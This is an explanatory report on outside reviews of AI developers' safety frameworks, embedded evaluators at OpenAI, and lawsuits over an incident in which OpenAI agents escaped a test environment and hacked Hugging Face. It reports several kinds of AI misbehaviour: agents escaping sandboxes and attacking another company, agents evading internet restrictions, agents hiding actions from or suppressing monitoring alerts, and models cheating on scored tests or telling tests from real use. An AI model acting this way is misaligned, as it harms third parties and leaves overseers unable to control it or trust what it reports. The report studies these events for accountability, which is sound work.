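Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override state laws that are less strict than the federal one but leave stricter ones in place. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. At the start of December 2026, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan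 was considering going ahead without him.

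## What have outside reviews of AI developers' frameworks found?

Most outside reviews of AI developers' safety frameworks have covered only the text, and they have found that it leaves developers a great deal of discretion. In 2026 OpenAI let a few outside researchers work on its premises. They found faults in its monitoring that nobody could have found from the text alone, but they were asked to examine OpenAI's models and safeguards, not to check whether it kept the commitments in its framework.

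### Scoring the text

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that 12 companies had published, as they had promised to do at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score means that a framework falls short of what those industries would expect.

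The criteria form four groups, each of which makes up a quarter of the overall score:

- risk identification, including looking for new kinds of risk
- risk analysis, including deciding how much risk is acceptable
- risk treatment, which covers safeguards
- risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. Each criterion has a checklist and a scale of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0%, and one with decent information but important gaps gets 50%. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers split the criteria between them for the first scoring, and two others reviewed every score.

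One criterion is having an executive specifically responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75%, the score for substantial detail with minor gaps. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% because they mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. The median was 0%, so at least seven of the 12 companies scored 0%. If this criterion made up a tenth of the governance score, Anthropic's 75% would add 7.5 points to that score and just under 2 points to its overall score.

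Anthropic came first overall with 34%, the average of its four group scores (26%, 21%, 41% and 49%). OpenAI was next with 33%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The order of the top two depends on how the groups are weighted. Without the governance group, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%.

No company reached 50% in any group. Stelling and colleagues consider risk analysis the weakest area, since 10 of the 12 companies scored below 22% on it. No company scored more than 10% on looking for new kinds of risk, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

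Governance had the best individual practices, but few companies used them. A framework that copied the best treatment of each governance criterion from any of the 12 frameworks would score 75%, while the median was 20%. Doing the same across all four groups of criteria would give 54%, so companies could score three times the median by copying promises their competitors had already made.

A high score shows only that a framework describes a process, which may still be poor. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company can score well for having capability thresholds but set them too high to catch a dangerous model. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The study gives the reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

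Some of the scores are out of date. The study assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades companies' safety practices more broadly. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. Staff collected public documents and companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each domain, and the institute averaged the grades.

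Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators. One might care most about whether a company promises to stop training a dangerous model, and another about whether its thresholds are measurable. This lets the experts use their judgement, but it makes their grades harder to trace to particular sentences in a framework than SaferAI's scores are.

In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives averages of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. Differences between neighbouring grades mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI would have reached it if one of the seven experts had graded it a step higher in every domain, which would have raised its average by about 0.04.

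The grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B− for Anthropic to F. The experts found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a release. For example, OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group, and the experts could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI linking a threshold breach to the decision to release a model. They also criticised four leading companies for weakening their promises to pause.

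The institute urged four companies to publish a full framework but failed only two companies on frameworks, so at least two without a full framework got a grade in the D range. The institute explains that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, which means the grades do not assess only the companies' own texts.

Rankings can change quickly between editions. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

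### Do the graders agree, and do good grades mean anything?

Five companies appear in both rankings. Of these, Anthropic is first, OpenAI second and xAI last in both. The rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, which SaferAI's researchers scored one percentage point apart. Two random orderings of five companies would be this similar only about 4% of the time. But the graders read many of the same documents and broadly agree on what good risk management looks like, so the similarity does not show that either ranking is right.

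A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scorecard measures. They counted only the promises in frameworks, and Meta's framework was more explicit about how a model might cause a catastrophe. Other graders also gave credit for work such as safety research.

It is harder to tell whether graders agree when they use the same method. The institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, and SaferAI's researchers discussed their scores until few disagreements remained. Neither shows readers how much two people grading the same framework separately would differ.

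There is also little evidence on whether high scores predict good behaviour. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan began publishing its own tests of AI models, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test used 25 scenarios in which a model could cheat to get a good score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Those results match the rankings, but Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok, at 62.8%. Two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads.

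These tests do not measure compliance either, since a developer could keep every promise in its framework and still release a model that cheats. Good grades also do not rule out serious failures. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the July 2026 index, and that same month its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Government tests before release

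Developers have let government institutes test some models before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British institutes and several private testers. The testers of its o3 model received early versions as well as the candidates for release. Governments fund the institutes, so they don't depend on fees from developers. But OpenAI invited the testers, and said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in the documents it publishes with its models.

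These tests can lead to quick fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

In 2026 the American government influenced when models were released. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess the model's abilities. The public release followed on 9 July. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of concerns about their hacking abilities. In practice, these interventions gave officials something like a power to object, but they concerned the models' abilities, not the companies' frameworks.

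Testing a model before release has also become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. An outside tester who sees only the finished model may be fooled in the same way as the developer.

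### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer can also check the developer's reasoning about a particular model. Anthropic's February 2026 policy relies on regular risk reports, in which the company argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. It wrote a pilot report in 2025 on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might secretly sabotage people's work.

Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to review the pilot report. METR read the unredacted text and published its own review in October 2025. It agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument. Readers could compare the two documents and decide which was more convincing.

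This kind of review goes further than scoring a framework because the reviewer asks whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. METR still had to rely largely on Anthropic's account of its own systems. It would have needed access to the company's records and staff to check that account.

### A promise of employee-level access

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

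OpenAI had already tried a small outside review. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and required the devices they used to stay on its premises.

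The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

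The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why time on site matters. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI, two at first and the rest on return visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the quoted criticism comes from the investigators' own report.

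In late September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle is that the developer should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but there is less reason to delay a finding that a company skipped a test, because publishing it would not help an attacker.

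### What the first evaluators could see

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows what each agreed to do. METR is examining reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI's controls | Six people for four months, with some training data, records and unreleased models | OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
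| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Versions of the model from different stages of training, and records of its behaviour | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception | Six weeks with selected models, tests and internal documents | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
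| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI chose all four organisations. It also approves each Transluce participant, and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff are accepting payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and workspace. This removes the fee that makes some auditors lenient. But Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

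The terms give the evaluators more freedom to publish than METR and Redwood had in the summer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, but the public would not be told if Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its testers.

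Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This restriction protects the company from rumours, but it means staff cannot easily use the evaluators to make a problem public.

### What the critics dispute

Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). When approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with a concern may prefer to say nothing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

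These restrictions matter most for a conduct review. An evaluator checking whether commercial pressure influenced a release would want to read what staff wrote at the time and talk to people who disagreed with the decision. The November terms are much better suited to finding out whether a model deceives its testers, which mainly requires the model, the tests and records of the model's behaviour.

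OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Companies have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who later joins a competitor could take secrets with them. That could justify supervised devices and a waiting period before evaluators change jobs, but it is a weaker reason for companies to control which employees evaluators may interview.

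Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, which requires independent assessment but not employee-level access. Mowshowitz noted that the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier promise, and thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from it. He still welcomed the programme because no law had forced OpenAI to accept any of the four.

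### Who checks compliance?

Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary. Where it is voluntary, outsiders can check a company's conduct only if the company agrees. Since their report came out in February 2026, the European Commission's enforcement powers have taken effect and Illinois has passed its audit law, though the audits have not begun. The embedded evaluators already have access to internal records, but on terms the developer negotiated.

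None of the four November assignments is an audit of OpenAI's compliance with its Preparedness Framework. Transluce may come closest in 2027, when it plans to study how OpenAI uses its test results when deciding whether a model is ready for release (Infobae, *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan*, 2026). Transluce would need to see what the decision-makers knew and when, but OpenAI has not yet settled how much access it will give.

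## Have AI developers done what their frameworks say?

No outside auditor has yet published a check of whether an AI developer kept the promises in its safety framework. The evidence comes from the companies' own announcements, a watchdog's complaint, press reports and undecided lawsuits. It covers a case in which a capability threshold led OpenAI to act, a dispute about what OpenAI's framework required, a pledge that Anthropic withdrew, and a break-in that OpenAI's framework did not prevent and that California law did not require the company to report.

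### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, Critical covers a model that could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets without human help, and so could do damage before any customer used it.

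On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 1 September OpenAI formally classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

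OpenAI said that tighter security for testing and training had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the cost or delays were.

OpenAI set the threshold, decided that Astra might have crossed it, and has a commercial reason to say so. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports one journalist's cynical view that OpenAI can advertise its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. The timing is a bigger difficulty, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than a month before the August announcement, which gave the company a strong reason to tighten its security whatever its framework required.

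An earlier decision by Anthropic is easier to attribute to its framework, because no comparable public incident had prompted it. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had passed the framework's threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need more safeguards?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 made the largest developers' frameworks binding. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that its framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities.

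The table compares the two readings, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cyber risk | High cyber risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods |
| Where the rule comes from | The framework | The framework, as clarified in the safety report released with the model |
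| Did the model meet the condition? | Yes, because OpenAI classed it as High | No, because it did not show long-range autonomy in testing |
| Evidence on autonomy | OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for working alone | Indirect tests, confirmed by OpenAI's own experts |
| Result | OpenAI broke its framework, and therefore SB 53 | OpenAI complied |

The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring safeguards for any model with High cyber risk, while OpenAI reads it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's own classification shows that the safeguards were compulsory, which an outsider could check by comparing two published documents. Under OpenAI's reading, the answer depends on how the company measured autonomy, and it has said that it lacks a definitive way to do so. An outsider would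 have to examine OpenAI's experiments and the judgement of its staff to check that measurement.

OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, replied that it didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated the plan before the release. His second point matters even if OpenAI's reading is correct. The company could have added the autonomy condition to the framework before launch. If the change was material, SB 53 would have required it to publish the new version with a justification. Instead, OpenAI interpreted its own rule in the safety report for the model that benefited from the interpretation.

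It is hard to predict how a court would interpret an unclear framework, because SB 53 has no rule for doing so. Judges often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, but they also tend to give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties.

The claim remains untested. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company may choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and tells the truth about it.

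### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic changed its plan for when it would pause. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. From 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

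Anthropic gave several reasons for its new policy. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It had also found capability thresholds more ambiguous than expected, because tests often could not show clearly whether a model had passed one. Governments had acted slowly, and the company thought it could not meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

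The argument about competitors depends on how many of a paused developer's customers switch to a competitor. Suppose two developers each serve half the market, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 1% if the careful one served everybody and 3% if the careless one did. The current chance is then 2%. If the careful developer pauses and all its customers switch, the chance rises to 3%. If only a quarter switch and the rest go without, the careless developer serves 62.5% of the original market and the chance falls to about 1.9%. On these figures, pausing reduces the risk if fewer than a third of the customers switch.

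The example leaves out how a pause would affect other companies' plans. A pause by a leading developer might persuade governments that the danger is real, or give rivals an excuse to pause as well. It might equally give a rival time to take the lead in research. Anthropic's condition about having a lead makes sense given that risk, since a company that is ahead can pause for a while without being overtaken.

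Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never reach a point that set off an alarm. The condition also means that Anthropic no longer promises to stop during a close race, when the pledge would be most useful because developers are most tempted to cut corners.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticized the industry more broadly that August. The Next Web quotes him as saying that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". His criticism applies less to Anthropic than to some of its competitors, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law.

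OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were also among the four companies that the Future of Life Institute's index criticised for weakening promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

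Anthropic did not breach its policy by dropping the pledge. It replaced the document openly and gave its reasons, so a reviewer who only compared its later conduct with version 3.0 would find nothing wrong. SB 53 did not prevent the change either. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate framework for complying with the California law and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer that does this can keep its more ambitious promises in a document that the law does not enforce.

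### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, and it relied on a closed test environment to contain them. The models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

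Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, before the public knew who was responsible, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had carried it out. According to KQED, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. METR later investigated and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. About 700 agents took part.

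OpenAI's framework was poorly suited to this situation. At the High level, its safeguard rules mostly cover what must be ready before release, but these agents caused harm during testing. Stricter rules for development apply at Critical, and a company normally has to test a model to find out whether it has reached that level. The test of hacking ability was itself the dangerous activity, so OpenAI needed strong containment before it knew the result.

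One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* notes that OpenAI described the other only as a more capable model it had not yet released. If OpenAI already had reason to think this second model might be at the Critical level, it arguably should have applied the stricter rules. Outsiders do not know what OpenAI had concluded about the model by then.

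### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

SB 53's reporting duty covers only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

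OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no injuries were reported, and the damage was far below what the Act counts as catastrophic. The last category covers models that deceive their own developer. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A lawyer could dispute this, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not deception. Even so, the state would have to show both deception and a materially greater catastrophic risk.

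A wider reporting duty would not necessarily have informed the public, because reports under the Act go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. KQED notes that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models under development had escaped at companies that did not disclose it.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law that it had once opposed. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, but it would not have covered an escape that OpenAI disclosed in July, a day before it announced its role in that attack. In the escape, a different model left its test environment and posted material on a public website, apparently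 without putting another organisation's confidential information at risk.

Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, the chief executive of an AI control company, who thought the proposal could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors that would find monitoring harder to afford. He added that the protections might be needed anyway.

### OpenAI's pauses after the break-in

OpenAI paused training twice in the two months after it disclosed the break-in. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, while smaller runs continued. The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not regard this as a pause in research or in products for customers.

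The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it had stopped training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI said the trigger came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. Press reports linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

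Florida had also asked a court that month, as part of a lawsuit filed in June, to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI mentioned the pause in its response. The request gave OpenAI a good reason to show a judge that it could restrain itself, but the timing does not prove that the request caused the pause.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in September. By 2 October he had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

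In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety assurances misled the public. He argues that the company described robust monitoring and secure test environments while it ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. He also cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that it could have foreseen the attack.

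The assurances differ in how easily a court could test them. "Robust" is partly a matter of opinion, and American judges have treated vague claims about corporate standards as aspirations. But a statement that staff constantly oversaw the tests is a factual claim, and OpenAI's records should show whether it is true. The outcome may depend on OpenAI's exact words and whether they referred to experimental models or only to released ones.

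Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. If he proves this, the case could become the most detailed public examination so far of whether a developer followed its written rules. He does not identify the policies or mention the Preparedness Framework in the opening allegations.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says the suit's two main legal claims are that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it created a public nuisance. Neither claim is brought under SB 53, but SB 53 could still play a part, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another law to show that a business practice was unlawful.

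The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but under the Unfair Competition Law the state does not have to prove that a business meant to deceive anyone. The older laws also let Bonta ask the court to make OpenAI improve its monitoring and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53's enforcement section provides for civil penalties.

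He seeks a smaller penalty for each violation, $2,500 per defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents and held both named OpenAI entities liable, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements. In a 2022 case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh, a California appeals court counted individual misleading communications and left the company owing about $302 million.

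OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK notes that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Nobody can calculate a rate from the number without knowing how OpenAI defines a loss of control and how many tests it ran. The number might include both harmless escapes and serious attacks, and it counts an episode involving hundreds of agents only once.

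The Hugging Face incident may not have been the only one of its kind. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Detrow and Myrow (2026) report California's allegation that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health statistics portal in June, a month before the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times. It also says it has not found another incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack. Bonta counters that OpenAI answered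 his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Bonta alleges that the attack resulted from a culture that neglected safety. Other developers have the same problem, which could help OpenAI argue that the attack resulted instead from the current limits of the technology, but it does not show that OpenAI took adequate care.

The suit may also make companies less candid. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A developer that publishes such findings gives its opponents evidence, which it could avoid by never looking for the problem. The earlier evidence on self-reporting suggests treating voluntary disclosures more leniently, but only if the company tells the regulator what happened in enough detail to investigate.

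### The suit against five developers

On 12 November, four days before California sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same court, seeking a much more drastic remedy. According to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, the groups want an immediate injunction to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best.

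The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they cannot reliably control. Much of its evidence comes from the companies' own statements, including the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also lists recent episodes, including a false report that an Anthropic model allegedly sent to the Philadelphia police.

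Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the groups rely on the Unfair Competition Law. They argue that the companies violated California's policy of promoting the safe development of frontier AI. Athrappully reports that the groups also cite a state law that bars developers from using their AI's autonomy as a defense.

To be entitled to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the groups, as private plaintiffs, must first show that they lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. That argument could succeed, since California's supreme court accepted a similar one in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. Persuading a judge to freeze research at five companies will probably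 be harder.

A judge who granted the injunction would have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking, or equally capable but cheaper to run. The order would also leave out developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral, which raises the question of whether customers would switch to them, as Anthropic's old pledge did.

The groups write in their complaint that no industry has the right "to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". That is broadly true if it means self-regulation without any outside control, but meat processors and chemical sites write their own safety plans with oversight from inspectors.

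Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times.

*OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September. Eight states sued the company in October over alleged harm to ChatGPT users and asked courts to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can align them with human values. Florida's request for an order against new models was still pending in mid-November.

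All the accusations in these lawsuits remain allegations. No court had ruled on California's claims by 17 November, according to International Business Times UK. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter the following Sunday, and it mentions no ruling.

### What made the companies act?

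The table separates what a framework required from other possible causes. The judgements in the last column are tentative because the companies have not published their internal discussions about these decisions.

| Action | Did the framework require it? | Other possible causes | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes, as a precaution | No comparable public incident | The framework |
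| OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex as High, February 2026 | Yes, if the model might have reached High | SB 53 had just made frameworks binding | The framework |
| OpenAI's disclosure of its role in the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Not clearly | Hugging Face had already announced the attack | The incident and publicity |
| The pause in Astra work that missed new security controls, August 2026 | Probably, if the model might be at Critical | The Hugging Face attack | Both |
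| The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, August 2026 | Not clearly | The Hugging Face attack | The incident |
| Restricted access to Astra's hacking abilities, September 2026 | Yes, in some form | Public concern after the attack | The framework, with added pressure |
| The pause in training the most capable models, September 2026 | Not clearly | A new escape, press reports and Florida's court request | Incidents |

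The frameworks seem to have most influenced model classification and release safeguards, which they were mainly written to cover. OpenAI's broader pauses came after its agents had escaped. A framework could have prompted similar pauses earlier if it had required the company to stop testing as soon as agents left their environment, even if no third party had been harmed.

Astra is the hardest case to judge. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to treat a possible Critical model differently, but the "strengthened" controls came after the attack had exposed weaknesses in the old ones. OpenAI might still have improved its security without the framework, but released Astra's hacking abilities more widely. If the attack had not happened, it might have classified Astra in the same way but trusted its existing test environments.

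The November lawsuits cannot have caused any of the actions in the table, since those actions all came earlier. So far, legal pressure has led to disclosure instead. OpenAI told an attorney general who was investigating the company that there had been more than 80 losses of control, a total that neither its framework nor SB 53's reporting duty had made it publish.
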